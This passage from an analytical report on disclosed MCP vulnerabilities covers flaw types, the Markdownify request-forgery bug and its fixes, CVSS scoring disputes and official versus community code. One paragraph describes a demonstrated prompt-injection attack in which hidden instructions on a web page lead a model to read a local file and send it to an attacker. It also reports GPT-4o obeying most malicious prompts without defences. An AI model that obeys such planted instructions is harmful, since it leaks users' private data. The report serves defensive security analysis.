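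The two studies' results are much closer when flaws are sorted by outcome. In He and colleagues' dataset, the attacker can run commands or code in 12 of the 23 genuine records (52%). These are the seven command injections, the four remote code executions and Flowise. In Shi and colleagues' study, command and code injections alone account for 29 of 53 flaws (55%), and some of the six unauthorized-access flaws may also let the attacker run commands or code.

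The rest of the difference comes from the samples. One study is limited to servers, but that doesn't explain the gap, which widens when clients and SDKs are left out of He and colleagues' dataset. Of its ten genuine server records, only two (20%) are command injections and five are path traversals. If every server flaw had a 51% chance of being command injection, a set of ten would contain two or fewer about 5% of the time. Chance could explain the low count, especially since three of the ten records come from the Git server and aren't independent. But the dataset also misses whole servers. Markdownify has at least four CVE records from 2025, and none of them is in the dataset. Only one of those four was among the missing records counted earlier, and adding the other three lowers the upper bound on recall from 74% to 68%.

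Shi and colleagues' figure is also hard to compare with one based on CVE records, because 18 of their flaws come from GitHub issues and their totals don't separate these from the 35 NVD records. Command injections could make up from 26% of the NVD records, if all 18 GitHub flaws were command injections, to 77%, if none were.

Girnus and colleagues report a third figure in TrendAI's study, where injection makes up over 60% of MCP flaws. They count command and code injection together (CWE-77, CWE-78 and CWE-94). The same grouping gives 55% in Shi and colleagues' data and 39% in the re-sorted records. However, only 664 of the 6,086 AI records in TrendAI's dataset (11%) had a weakness type, and the report doesn't give the number for MCP. If MCP records were typical, about 11 of the 102 had a type, and "over 60%" would mean about seven records. It can hardly mean 60% of all 102, because MCP would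 then account for well over half of the entries for these weaknesses across all AI software. The figure is therefore weak evidence that injection makes up a high share of MCP flaws.

### CVE-2025-5276 in code

Markdownify's web-page tool takes one argument, the address of the page to convert. Its description in the protocol gives the argument's name, type and purpose but doesn't mention which addresses are allowed. Simplified from the code that Shi and colleagues print, the server originally worked like this:

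```
url = address from the tool call
if url is empty: stop
page = fetch(url)
return page as Markdown
```

The first line is the source and the third is the sink. Between them, the code checks only whether the address is empty. GCVE (2025) lists two more tools with the same flaw, one for Bing searches and one for YouTube pages.

The maintainers' first fix added two checks before the fetch:

```
if url is not http or https: stop
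if the host is a private IP address: stop
```

This blocks a private address written as a number. But an attacker can also use a host name that resolves to a private address, and the new check didn't resolve host names. The fetch function also followed redirects automatically, so a public page could pass both checks and then redirect the server to a private address. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-65512* (2025) covers both bypasses. Because the failed fix has its own CVE number, Markdownify counts twice in any tally of request forgeries, and it may account for two of the three in Shi and colleagues' dataset.

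A more complete repair would look like this:

```
for the first url and for every redirect:
    address = look up the host
    if address is private: stop
    fetch the page from exactly that address
```

The last line matters because an attacker who controls a domain could otherwise change where it leads between the check and the fetch.

It isn't clear which release, if any, has such a repair. The CVE record for the original flaw, last updated in August 2026, lists versions before 1.0.0 as affected. INCIBE lists the bypass as affecting 0.0.2 and earlier, but Snyk, a company that tracks flaws in open-source packages, lists version 1.1.0 as still vulnerable to it. Someone who upgrades to 1.0.0 because of the CVE record may remain exposed.

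Other developers have made the same mistake since. GitLab's *GHSA-mrvx-jmjw-vggc* (2026) describes an MCP server for the search engine SearXNG that checked host names against a blocklist without resolving them to IP addresses. The notice calls the flaw request forgery "via DNS rebinding bypass", so a keyword search could put it under either type. Rebinding isn't necessary, though, because a host name that always resolves to a private address also gets past the check.

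In an ordinary request forgery, the attacker sends the address to the server, but in Markdownify's case the model can supply it. Snyk's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-markdownify-server package, versions* (2025) demonstrates an attack in which the user asks for a web page that contains hidden instructions for the model to read a local file with another Markdownify tool, then fetch an address on the attacker's server with the file's contents attached. The file-reading tool had a separate flaw, recorded in OSV's *CVE-2025-5273* (2025). The attacker therefore relies on the model to combine the tools and fill in their arguments. This route matters most for servers that use stdio, because a stranger usually has no other way to send them a request.

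The model may also refuse. Shi and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with 792 malicious prompts based on flaws in real servers. Without added defences, 57% succeeded. When they added a warning about the specific risk to each tool's description and had the model reconsider its calls, 0.04% succeeded. The server code was the same in both cases, so the drop came from the model's judgement. GPT-4o is an old model, though, and current ones may well do better without these defences.

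### Old mistakes or a product of the design

Most of the disclosed flaws look more like ordinary programming mistakes than results of MCP's design, but the design does seem responsible for a sizeable minority. Girnus et al. write that MCP "creates command injection risks by design". He et al. likewise blame missing security requirements in the protocol's specification more than individual developers.

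In their own case studies, He and colleagues examined six flaws in detail and found that none required a new attack technique, which supports the ordinary explanation. Orval is an example of how little MCP can have to do with a flaw. One of its first two flaws was in the part that generates MCP code, but the other was in the core code generator, where the developers had made a similar mistake with a different piece of text.

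Shi and colleagues collected 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers and found that only 5% were for running terminal commands, yet command injection makes up half of the flaws in their study. Many of the command injection flaws are therefore probably in tools with some other purpose, whose developers used the shell for convenience. The comparison is rough, because the flaws come from a partly different set of servers and a flawed server may have many tools.

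He et al. found protocol-level gaps in only three of their records. They argue that such gaps also caused other flaws indirectly, by leaving room for unsafe defaults. That is plausible for network settings and logins but less convincing for command injection and path traversal, because a specification can require input validation but can't ensure that developers implement it correctly.

The case for blaming the design is strongest for flaws in how applications add and start servers. A client that uses stdio starts the server itself, so the settings for each server include a command to run, and anyone who can change those settings can run commands. JFrog's *Flowise OS command remote code execution* (2025) says the MCP feature in Flowise "is designed to execute OS commands"; the flaw was that the wrong people could use it. LibreChat, Zed, MCPJam Inspector and the desktop application Dive had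 versions of the same problem. In Dive, a malicious link could add a server without proper confirmation. These are five of the 23 genuine records. Escaping the text wouldn't have fixed any of them, because the text is supposed to be a command. The application has to control who may add a server and ask the user before it starts one.

The flaws in the two DNS rebinding records also stem partly from the protocol's design, since it encourages people to run small web servers on their own machines and the official TypeScript SDK didn't protect those servers by default. That brings the total to seven of 23, or 30%. MCP contributes to the other flaws mainly as it did in the Markdownify example, by letting a stranger's text reach code that the stranger couldn't otherwise reach.

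TrendAI's data offer only a limited test of whether MCP is unusual. The three injection types make up at most 16% of the AI records with a known weakness type, compared with over 60% for MCP. But the AI records include many memory errors in graphics drivers and cross-site scripting flaws in web applications. Most MCP servers can hardly have those flaws, because they have no web pages of their own and are usually written in languages that manage memory automatically. The remaining types would therefore make up a larger share of the MCP records even if the protocol had no effect.

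A better test would compare the number of flaws per server with the number in similar small programs that don't use MCP. He et al. suggest future work on a related comparison, between MCP and other ways of connecting models to tools.

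## How severe the disclosed flaws are

He et al. rate 87.5% of their MCP flaws critical or high, the top two severity bands. Girnus et al. put the share at 38.2%. Most of the gap probably comes from records without a score, which Girnus et al. appear to include in their total. A clear majority of scored MCP flaws seem to be critical or high.

Individual ratings are less reliable. One flaw in the official Git server is rated medium, high or critical, depending on who scored it and which version of CVSS they used.

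### Calculating a base score

FIRST, a US non-profit organisation, owns CVSS. People usually quote the base score, which covers the properties of a flaw that stay the same over time and across users. Under version 3.1, defined in FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, the scorer answers eight questions, and seven of the answers have a numerical weight.

| Metric | Question | Possible answers |
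|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | From where can the attacker reach the flaw? | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Does success depend on conditions outside the attacker's control? | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | Does the attacker need an account or rights first? | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Does someone other than the attacker have to take part? | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
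| Scope (S) | Can the harm spread beyond what the flawed component controls? | Unchanged or changed (selects the formula) |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability (C, I, A) | How much can the attacker read, alter or disrupt? | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 (for each) |

If the scope is unchanged and there is at least some impact, the formula is:

```
impact         = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))
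exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
base score     = impact + exploitability
                 (at most 10, rounded up to one decimal)
```

NIST rated CVE-2025-68145, the path traversal flaw in the Git server (mcp-server-git), for example, as exploitable over a network with low attack complexity, no privileges and no user interaction (GCVE, 2025). It rated the scope as unchanged, the impact on confidentiality and integrity as high, and the impact on availability as none.

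```
impact         = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 1)            = 5.177
exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85        = 3.887
base score     = 5.177 + 3.887 = 9.064, rounded up       = 9.1
```

Scores of 9.0 or higher are critical, 7.0 to 8.9 high, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 low. NIST's answers therefore put this flaw just inside the critical range.

A base score rates how much damage an attack could do and how easy it would be, not how likely anyone is to attempt one. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that a flaw will be attacked in the next 30 days. According to CVELogic's *CVE-2025-6514*, the EPSS estimate for the mcp-remote flaw rose from 12% to 47% in one update in June 2026, while its base score stayed at 9.6. CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities includes a flaw only if there is evidence of real attacks, whatever its score.

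### Choices that matter for agent tools

The formula is exact, but several of the questions have no obvious answer when an attacker works through a model.

It can be unclear whether a flaw's attack vector should be classed as network. A stranger can't connect to a Git server that runs over stdio, but hostile text in a web page or a code repository can lead the model to send it a dangerous argument.

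Scorers had the same problem with malicious documents long before MCP. Flashpoint explains that CVSS version 3 treats a flaw in a PDF reader as local, even if the attacker sends the file remotely. Tripwire found that FIRST's guidance contradicted itself, because the user guide said "local" but a worked example was scored "network". FIRST (2023) advises "local" in its version 4.0 user guide when one program receives malicious data over the network and passes it to a separate program that has the flaw. An AI application that passes hostile text to a stdio server closely fits that description, so "local" seems the better answer for such a server. NIST and GitHub nevertheless chose "network" for all three of the Git server's flaws from 2025.

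There is a case for their choice. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* version 4.0 specification, a base score assumes the reasonable worst case across the environments where people run the software. Someone could put the Git server behind a bridge that accepts requests over HTTP. The argument is stronger for SDKs, because their maintainers can't know what others will build with them. FIRST advises scorers to assume a reasonable worst case for software libraries too.

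User interaction is easier to score. If an attacker sends a request straight to the server, no other person has to take part. If the attack goes through a model, the user normally has to ask for something first, such as a summary of a repository, so "required" fits. The model's tool call doesn't count, because the metric only covers actions by people. CVSS 4.0 divides interaction into "passive", for ordinary use, and "active", for deliberate steps such as dismissing a warning. GitHub chose "passive" for all three Git server flaws.

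NIST rated user interaction as "required" for two of the three flaws and "none" for CVE-2025-68145, although an attacker can reach all three in much the same way. If NIST had chosen "required" for all three, none would be critical under its scores.

The model might also refuse, and since the attacker can't control whether it does, this could justify rating attack complexity as "high". NIST and GitHub both chose "low". That may have been fair for the undefended GPT-4o that Shi and colleagues tested, which followed 57% of the malicious prompts. A "low" rating would be harder to justify for an application whose model refuses almost all of them, although a base score isn't supposed to depend on one user's setup.

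Here is how the score for CVE-2025-68145 changes with these answers, keeping the high impact on confidentiality and integrity:

| View of the attack | Change from NIST's answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker sends requests to the server over a network | None | 9.1, critical |
| The user sets off the attack by asking for something | UI required | 8.1, high |
| The server is local, but no user is needed | AV local | 7.7, high |
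| The server is local and the user sets off the attack | AV local, UI required | 7.1, high |
| The same, and the model may refuse | AV local, UI required, AC high | 6.3, medium |
| The attack comes over a network, the user sets it off, and the harm spreads beyond the server | UI required, scope changed | 9.3, critical |

Changing only one of NIST's answers lowers the score by 1.7 points if attack complexity becomes high, 1.4 if the attack becomes local, and 1.0 if user interaction becomes required. Changing the scope raises the score, because CVSS 3.1 then uses a different impact formula and multiplies the total by 1.08.

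Scope is also hard to judge for agent tools. The Git server can usually open any file that its user can, so one scorer may consider a stolen repository within the server's control, while another considers it off-limits to the server. The mcp-remote flaw and CVE-2025-68143, which let the Git server create repositories in any folder, have the same CVSS 3.1 answers except on scope. JFrog chose "changed" for mcp-remote, which gave a score of 9.6 (critical), while NIST chose "unchanged" for the Git server, which gave 8.8 (high).

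### The same flaws under different scorers

The table collects scores for six well-known flaws. GitHub's are for version 4.0 and all the others for version 3.1.

| Flaw | GitHub (4.0) | NIST (3.1) | Another scorer (3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143, Git server, repositories in any folder | 6.5, medium | 8.8, high | GitLab: 8.8, high |
| CVE-2025-68144, Git server, argument injection | 6.3, medium | 7.1, high | GitLab: 7.1, high |
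| CVE-2025-68145, Git server, path traversal | 6.4, medium | 9.1, critical | GitLab: 8.1, high |
| CVE-2025-49596, MCP Inspector, missing authentication | 9.4, critical | Not compared | GitLab: 9.6, critical |
| CVE-2025-58444, MCP Inspector, cross-site scripting | 8.6, high | Not compared | Not compared |
| CVE-2025-6514, mcp-remote, command injection | None | None | JFrog: 9.6, critical |

NVD's *CVE-2025-68145 Detail*, the official record, includes GitHub's severity score of 6.4. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) gives 8.1 rather than NIST's 9.1 only because it lists user interaction as required. For the other two Git server flaws, the scores in GitLab's *CVE-2025-68143* and *CVE-2025-68144* match the NIST scores listed by GCVE (2025) and the vulnerability tracker Intruder.

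GitHub's scores for the Git server are lower mainly because of a change in CVSS 4.0. As Sophos explains, scorers now rate the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any "subsequent" systems that the attack also affects. GitHub attributed all of the harm from the three Git server flaws to subsequent systems.

GitHub rated the MCP Inspector flaw as having high impact on both the vulnerable and the subsequent systems, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-49596 Detail* (2025). Its ratings for CVE-2025-68143 differ only in the impact on the vulnerable system, but that flaw scores 6.5 and the MCP Inspector flaw scores 9.4. The higher impact rating therefore raises the score by 2.9 points, more than any single change to NIST's answers in the worked example.

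GitHub's choice to record no impact on "the vulnerable system" makes sense if the term means only the server program, which is not affected when an attacker reads someone's repository. It makes less sense if the term means the computer, because the repository is usually on the same disk. The maintainers may well have made this choice, since GitHub's score for CVE-2025-53110 also came from them. In OSV's *CVE-2026-44429*, the vector for a flaw in the MCP project's registry also records no impact on the vulnerable system.

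The same judgment can move scores in opposite directions under the two versions. If a scorer decides that the harm from CVE-2025-68145 falls outside the Git server, version 3.1 treats this as a changed scope, and the score rises from 8.1 to 9.3. Version 4.0 counts all the impact as being on subsequent systems, and the score falls to 6.4. A tally that combines the two versions can therefore rank flaws partly by which version the scorer used.

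Some databases also obscure who assigned a score. The mcp-remote score of 9.6 in GCVE (2025) comes from JFrog, which discovered the flaw and assigned its CVE number. NIST, which runs the NVD, has not added a score of its own. But vuln.today's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025) labels the 9.6 as the "Primary rating from NVD", so someone who copied it from there could easily mistake JFrog's score for an independent government assessment.

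### Why one study finds 87.5% and the other 38.2%

He and colleagues list 14 of their 24 records as critical, 7 as high, 2 as medium and 1 as low. They don't say who assigned these ratings, and at least some are doubtful. They call all three Git server flaws critical, but the scores in their own reference list for two of them are high under CVSS version 3 (8.1 and 7.1) and medium under version 4.0 (6.4 and 6.3). The reference list also swaps the two flaws' scores. The 8.1 and 6.4 belong to CVE-2025-68145, and the 7.1 and 6.3 belong to CVE-2025-68144.

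NIST's score of 9.1 probably can't explain the label, because He and colleagues closed their dataset in February and NIST probably scored the Git server flaws on 14 April 2026. That is the date of their last update in CVELogic's *lfprojects model_context_protocol_servers CVE Vulnerabilities*. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), which copies a record last modified on 18 December 2025, has no NVD score under version 3. The imfht listing rates all three flaws critical, but its scores are AI-generated. It gives CVE-2025-68145 a 9.8, which is higher than any score from the human scorers in the table.

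These mistakes affect the 87.5% less than one might expect. With GitLab's scores for the Git server, three flaws move from critical to high, which lowers the number of critical flaws from 14 to 11 but leaves the combined share of critical and high flaws unchanged. With GitHub's scores, all three become medium and the share falls to 18 of 24, or 75%. Adding three of the flaws that the dataset missed (those in mcp-remote and MCP Inspector, and CVE-2025-53110) would raise the original share slightly, to 24 of 27, or 89%.

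TrendAI's lower figure, 38.2%, is the share of MCP records with a score of at least 7.0, but Girnus and colleagues don't specify whether they divided by all 102 MCP records or only by those with a score. Either is possible, since 39 of 102 and 21 of 55 both round to 38.2%.

The first reading, in which the totals include unscored records, is much more likely. Across all of TrendAI's AI records, 1,593 are critical or high, which is 48.9% of the 3,257 records with a score and 26.2% of all 6,086. The shares for its eight categories range from 18% to 46.5%, and their average, weighted by category size, is about 30%. That is close to 26.2% and far from 48.9%. The categories overlap, so the average needn't match exactly. The report at one point mistakenly describes the 26.2% as a share of "scored" records.

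So TrendAI probably found 39 critical or high flaws among 102 records, many of them unscored. It doesn't give the number of MCP records with a score. As an illustration, suppose MCP had the same scoring rate as AI records in general, 53.5%:

- Records with a score = 102 × 0.535 = about 55
- Share of scored records that are critical or high = 39 ÷ 55 = about 71%

The true share could be anywhere from 38%, if every MCP record had a score, to 100%, if only the 39 severe ones did. It would match He and colleagues' 87.5% if about 44% of the records had a score. If the true share were 71%, a random sample of 24 would reach 87.5% or more only about 5% of the time, so chance alone probably wouldn't explain the gap. But the true share could well be above 71%, and He and colleagues' sample wasn't random, so the two results may be consistent.

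The scoring rate for MCP may well be below 53.5%, because TrendAI used only version 3 scores. When TrendAI queried its database on 28 January 2026, the Git server flaws probably had only GitHub's version 4.0 scores, so they would have counted as unscored. A flaw listed as unscored in TrendAI's data may therefore have been rated elsewhere, and it may be severe.

### Are MCP flaws unusually severe?

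He and colleagues describe their share as high compared with typical distributions for all software, and suggest that MCP servers' access to files, databases and other services may be the reason. Neither they nor Girnus and colleagues give a figure for all software. The closest comparison available is with other AI software.

If MCP and the other AI categories have similar scoring rates, MCP flaws are about as severe as those in other recent AI software, perhaps slightly less so. MCP's share of 38.2% is well above the 26.2% for AI records overall, but half of those records concern graphics processors and other AI hardware, where the share is only 18%. The share is higher than MCP's for the AI supply chain (46.5%), tools for large language models (45.1%) and agentic AI (40.5%).

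These shares also depend on what people choose to look for and publish. Researchers with limited time will usually prefer a flaw that gives control of a machine to one that leaks a file name. A maintainer may fix a minor bug without requesting a CVE number. He and colleagues also checked their dataset against reports from security companies, which tend to write about serious flaws.

TrendAI has some evidence of this effect from its own bug bounty programme, the Zero Day Initiative, which pays researchers for flaws. Eight of the 35 AI flaws it received (23%) were critical, compared with 11.1% of scored AI records. Girnus and colleagues take the higher share as a sign that these flaws are closer to what attackers want. A simpler explanation is that researchers submit their best finds when they are paid. Eight critical cases are too few for the exact ratio to mean much.

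Closer scrutiny may reveal more of the milder flaws. CVE-2026-27735, a path traversal flaw in the Git server that became public in February 2026, has a score of 6.4 in CVELogic's listing. In *mcp vulnerabilities*, the security company Kodem labels three 2026 records for the official Python SDK as medium. One of them concerns a server that accepts login tokens meant for a different server. Four records are too few to establish a trend, and some official flaws get low scores because of how GitHub applies version 4.0. But a smaller share of severe flaws in later counts wouldn't necessarily mean that MCP software had become safer, because people may have started to report smaller problems as well.

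### NIST's new scoring policy

Until April 2026, NIST aimed to assign its own severity score to every CVE record, even if the CNA had already supplied one. It stopped doing this routinely on 15 April, when it also began to enrich priority records first. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that day that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

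AlgeriaTech's *What NIST actually changed* reports that NIST aims to enrich known exploited flaws within one business day, and that "critical software" includes products with elevated privileges, control over networks or access to sensitive data. NIST also no longer routinely reanalyses records that others have changed. Anyone can still email NIST to request a score, even for high-impact flaws it has left unscheduled (The Hacker News, 2026), but NIST promises to handle such requests only as its resources allow.

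The timing of NIST's scoring seems to have made a large difference to the Git server's severity ratings. NIST rated one of the three 2025 flaws critical and the other two high, and if it did score them on 14 April, that was one day before the change. A similar flaw published a month later would probably have only GitHub's rating, which has so far been medium for every flaw in this server.

Later severity tallies could therefore change even if the flaws don't. A count that uses only version 3 scores, as TrendAI's does, will probably leave more records unscored, because GitHub often supplies only a version 4.0 score for MCP flaws. If those unscored records stay in the total, the share rated critical or high will fall.

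The share of scored records that are severe may rise at the same time, because NIST scores known exploited flaws first and people are more likely to request a score for a flaw that worries them. As a hypothetical example, suppose NIST had scored 55 of 100 records and found 39 of them severe. That would be 39% of all records and 71% of the scored ones. If it scored only 30 of 100 similar records under the new policy and found 25 severe, the shares would be 25% and 83%. Two people could therefore report opposite trends from the same database.

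Using only the CNA's scores would avoid the break in April 2026, but the ratings still wouldn't all be comparable, because JFrog scored mcp-remote under CVSS 3.1 and GitHub scored the official servers under CVSS 4.0. Some CNAs give no score. The most useful tally would give separate totals for each CVSS version and scorer, and count unscored records in a separate row.

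## Official code and community code

The MCP project's own code had at least 42 published advisories by November 2026, 30 of them for its SDKs. This code accounts for about 12% of the MCP CVE records from 2025. That share is high for 13 repositories in an ecosystem with thousands of servers, but researchers examine this code far more closely than a typical server's, so the share is weak evidence about the code's quality.

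Who owns a flaw can also affect how many flaws are counted. In April 2026, the security company OX Security traced flaws in more than a dozen products to one behaviour of the official SDKs. Anthropic considers that behaviour intended, so the resulting CVE records are all for other products.

### Three groups of owners

Official code is the code the MCP project maintains: its SDKs, the reference servers that demonstrate the protocol, the debugging tool MCP Inspector, and the registry, a public directory of servers. Vendor code is an MCP server or client that a company publishes for its own product. Community code is MCP code from anyone else.

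Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*, so "official" code is no longer Anthropic's. Databases still list the owner under different names. Most official records are under "modelcontextprotocol", but CVELogic has the reference servers under "lfprojects", and Radical Notion's *anthropic MCP TypeScript SDK Vulnerabilities* has one SDK record under "anthropic". A search for only one of these names will miss some flaws in official code.

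Some cases are harder to place:

- An archived reference server is still official, because the people who run it got it from the project. If another developer copies the code and maintains the copy, the copy is community code.
- GitHub's MCP server for GitHub is vendor code. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* describes a flaw in which the server ran some queries for every user with the first user's credentials.
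- A server for GitLab from the outside publisher yoda.digital is community code, although the product belongs to a company. It offered all 86 of its tools without authentication, according to GitLab.
- The proxy mcp-remote is community code. Its popularity doesn't make it official.
- Public bodies publish servers too. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, names France's digital agency DINUM and an Indonesian city. A public body isn't a company, but a server it publishes for its own service fits better with vendor code than with community code.

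Names can also mislead. MCPJam Inspector is separate from the project's MCP Inspector, although both had flaws that let outsiders run commands. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Mcpjam/Inspector package* calls MCPJam's flaw the more severe of the two because the attacker doesn't have to trick anyone into clicking a link.

### The official project's advisories

The table compares the 19 CVE records in *modelcontextprotocol — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories*, which runs to April 2026, with the most recent count for each part of the project.

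| Code | April 2026 listing | Most recent count | Date of that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python SDK | 3 | 10 | November 2026 |
| TypeScript SDK | 2 | 8 | October 2026 |
| Ruby SDK | 1 | 6 | November 2026 |
| Go SDK | 3 | 4 | May 2026 |
| Java SDK | 2 | 2 | April 2026 |
| Reference servers | 6 | 6 | April 2026 |
| MCP Inspector | 2 | 2 | June 2026 |
| Registry | 0 | 4 | May 2026 |
| Total | 19 | 42 | |

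The Python and Ruby figures come from Kodem. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* has only seven Python entries, all among Kodem's ten. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) covers a flaw from September that doesn't clearly match any title on Kodem's list, so there may be an eleventh.

Snyk's *@modelcontextprotocol/sdk* listed three flaws in the TypeScript SDK by April 2026. One of them, CVE-2026-0621, is absent from the listing of 19, probably because it is the record filed under "anthropic". KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) reports that the project published five more advisories on 20 October.

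The fourth Go advisory covers a flaw introduced by an earlier fix. The SDK had treated message fields such as "method" and "METHOD" as the same, so its developers switched to a different parser. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Go-Sdk package*, the new parser ignored invisible null characters at the end of field names, so it also treated different names as the same.

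GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* lists the registry's four advisories. In one, the registry skipped its package ownership check whenever an outside service rate-limited it. The Inspector's advisory count hasn't changed since 2025, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Modelcontextprotocol/Inspector package*.

The total of 42 is a minimum. Several of the counts stop in spring 2026, and the total covers only five of the ten official SDKs that flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* names. It leaves out the Kotlin, C#, Swift, PHP and Rust SDKs.

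The figure for reference servers may be especially low. In early 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* for the reference server repository described the servers as educational examples and declared the repository "not eligible for security vulnerability reporting". Flaws there can still get CVE numbers, as the six existing records show, but a researcher who reads the policy may not report a flaw, or may publish it elsewhere.

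Official SDK flaws also differ in type from the flaws in the wider datasets. None of the 22 advisories for the Python, Ruby, Go and Java SDKs mentions command injection in its title. Most concern sessions, login tokens, exhausted memory or requests from hostile web pages, probably because an SDK mainly manages connections, while a server runs the commands and opens the files. A dataset with a larger share of SDK records will therefore tend to show less command injection.

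Eleven of the 42 advisories date from 2025 and at least 31 from 2026, an increase of about 180%. That is within the 89% to 195% increase that TrendAI's forecast implies for all MCP records, although a few of the 42 advisories may have no CVE number.

### He and colleagues' records by owner

He and colleagues don't sort their records by owner, but five of the 24 concern official code, three in the Git server and two in the TypeScript SDK. Excluding CVE-2025-68205, which concerns a Linux audio driver, the share is five of 23, or 22%.

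The official project had 13 CVE records by mid-February 2026, so the dataset includes only 38% of them. Five of the eight that it lacks were not among the missing records counted earlier:

- CVE-2025-53365 and CVE-2025-53366, two ways to crash a server built with the Python SDK.
- CVE-2025-58444, the cross-site scripting flaw in MCP Inspector.
- CVE-2025-66416, the Python SDK's lack of protection against DNS rebinding.
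- CVE-2026-25536, a flaw in the TypeScript SDK that could leak one client's data to another.

Adding these five lowers the upper bound on the dataset's recall from 68% to 59%.

TrendAI's larger count gives a lower official share. The project had 11 CVE records in 2025 if the three Git server flaws are dated to December, as in the listing, rather than to 20 January, as Endor Labs has it. If TrendAI's 95 records for that year include all 11, the official share is 12%. He and colleagues probably got a higher share because they missed a larger proportion of the vendor and community records than of the official ones.

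They do sort the records by component. The last column of this table moves three records that seem to have the wrong label.

| Component | As published | Without the audio driver | After moving three records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 11 (46%) | 10 (43%) | 8 (35%) |
| Client | 8 (33%) | 8 (35%) | 11 (48%) |
| SDK | 5 (21%) | 5 (22%) | 4 (17%) |

LibreChat, Flowise and the document-search application WeKnora all had flaws that let the wrong people supply the command for starting an MCP server. He et al. label LibreChat a client, Flowise a server and WeKnora an SDK. All three are applications that connect to MCP servers, so "client" fits best. It also fits MCPJam Inspector, which they label a server. With these changes, clients become the largest group.

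Only two of the five SDK records in this dataset are for official SDKs, so "SDK" can't be treated as meaning "official". Another of the five is for Arcade MCP, a toolkit from outside the project.

### Why a share is not a rate

The 12% share alone doesn't show whether official code is safer or more dangerous than other code. That comparison requires dividing each group's records by the amount of code in it. The official project has 13 repositories if each SDK counts as one and all the reference servers together count as one. For everything else, the best available denominator is Forkast's figure of 15,930 active public servers in August 2026.

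- Official code in 2025: 11 records ÷ 13 repositories = 0.85 per repository
- All other code in 2025: 84 records ÷ 15,930 servers = 0.005 per server

By this measure, official repositories average about 160 times as many disclosed flaws. The comparison is rough because there were fewer servers in 2025 and some of the 84 records concern clients. But even with a quarter as many servers, the ratio would be about 40.

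The gap is much smaller when official code is compared with well-known projects. Shi and colleagues found 25 advisories in 100 popular MCP server projects by February 2026, or 0.25 per project. The official project had 13 CVE records in 13 repositories by then, or 1.0 per repository, four times the rate. Adding the 18 flaws that Shi and colleagues found only in GitHub issues would reduce the ratio to a little over two, but the official repositories may also have flaws reported only in issues.

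So most of the apparent gap probably comes from differences in how much attention projects get. Official code may still have more flaws, but the remaining difference is too small to show it. That difference could also arise because researchers probably examine official SDKs even more than other popular projects, and because the repository for reference servers contains several programs.

The chance that a flaw gets a public record also depends on how maintainers handle reports. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* for the specification and SDKs, every official SDK repository accepts private vulnerability reports. A hobbyist maintainer may have no process for private reports, and may fix a flaw without publishing an advisory or never reply.

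Suppose an official SDK and a hobby server each have ten flaws. If researchers find half of the SDK's flaws and the project publishes 90% of those, the SDK will have 4.5 records on average. If they find 2% of the hobby server's flaws and its owner publishes half of those, the server will have 0.1. The SDK would then have 45 times as many records for the same number of flaws.

Dividing the number of disclosed flaws by use could reverse the ranking. The TypeScript SDK had 37.3 million downloads in one month in late 2025, according to ecosyste.ms' *@modelcontextprotocol/sdk*, so it would have very few disclosed flaws per download. But downloads are a poor measure of users because automated systems often download the same package many times.

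### One flaw, one record?

The DNS rebinding flaw in the TypeScript SDK has a single CVE record, although a huge number of programs use the SDK. The flaw affected only servers that accepted HTTP requests on the user's own machine without authentication, so programs that used only stdio were not exposed. The record doesn't show how many programs were vulnerable.

Sometimes a dependent project publishes its own advisory for a flaw in an SDK. The maintainers of mcp-handler, which relies on the TypeScript SDK, did this for CVE-2026-25536, the SDK's data leak. GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026) includes their explanation that the root cause is in the SDK, not in mcp-handler. A count of CVE records will include this flaw once, but a count of advisories will include it twice. If every dependent project published its own advisory, the advisory count could reach the thousands.

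Different SDKs can also repeat the same mistake. The TypeScript, Python, Go, Java and Ruby SDKs all lacked protection against DNS rebinding. Each SDK got its own CVE number, and Python later got a second for the same gap in an older type of connection. The Python and Ruby SDKs also made the same two mistakes in handling sessions, and the Python and TypeScript SDKs both accepted login tokens meant for a different service. Counting each of these mistakes once would reduce the 42 official advisories to 34.

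Under the project's policy, maintainers should check whether a flaw affects other SDKs and coordinate so that they can publish together. This only partly worked for DNS rebinding. The TypeScript and Python records came out on the same day in December 2025, but the Go and Java records followed four months later.

Vendor code has the same problem. Google, JPMorgan and the database company Weaviate fixed the same type of request forgery flaw as the two public bodies that Stanciuc names. If all five organizations wrote their servers separately, the rules call for five CVE numbers.

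### OX Security's disclosure

OX Security's findings concern the commands that start stdio servers. In the Python SDK, a developer supplies a command and its arguments, such as "python" and "myapp.py", and the SDK runs them. OX's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that the SDK will run any command, even one that doesn't start an MCP server. In that case the SDK reports an error, but only after the command has run. This is dangerous when an application takes the command from an untrusted source.

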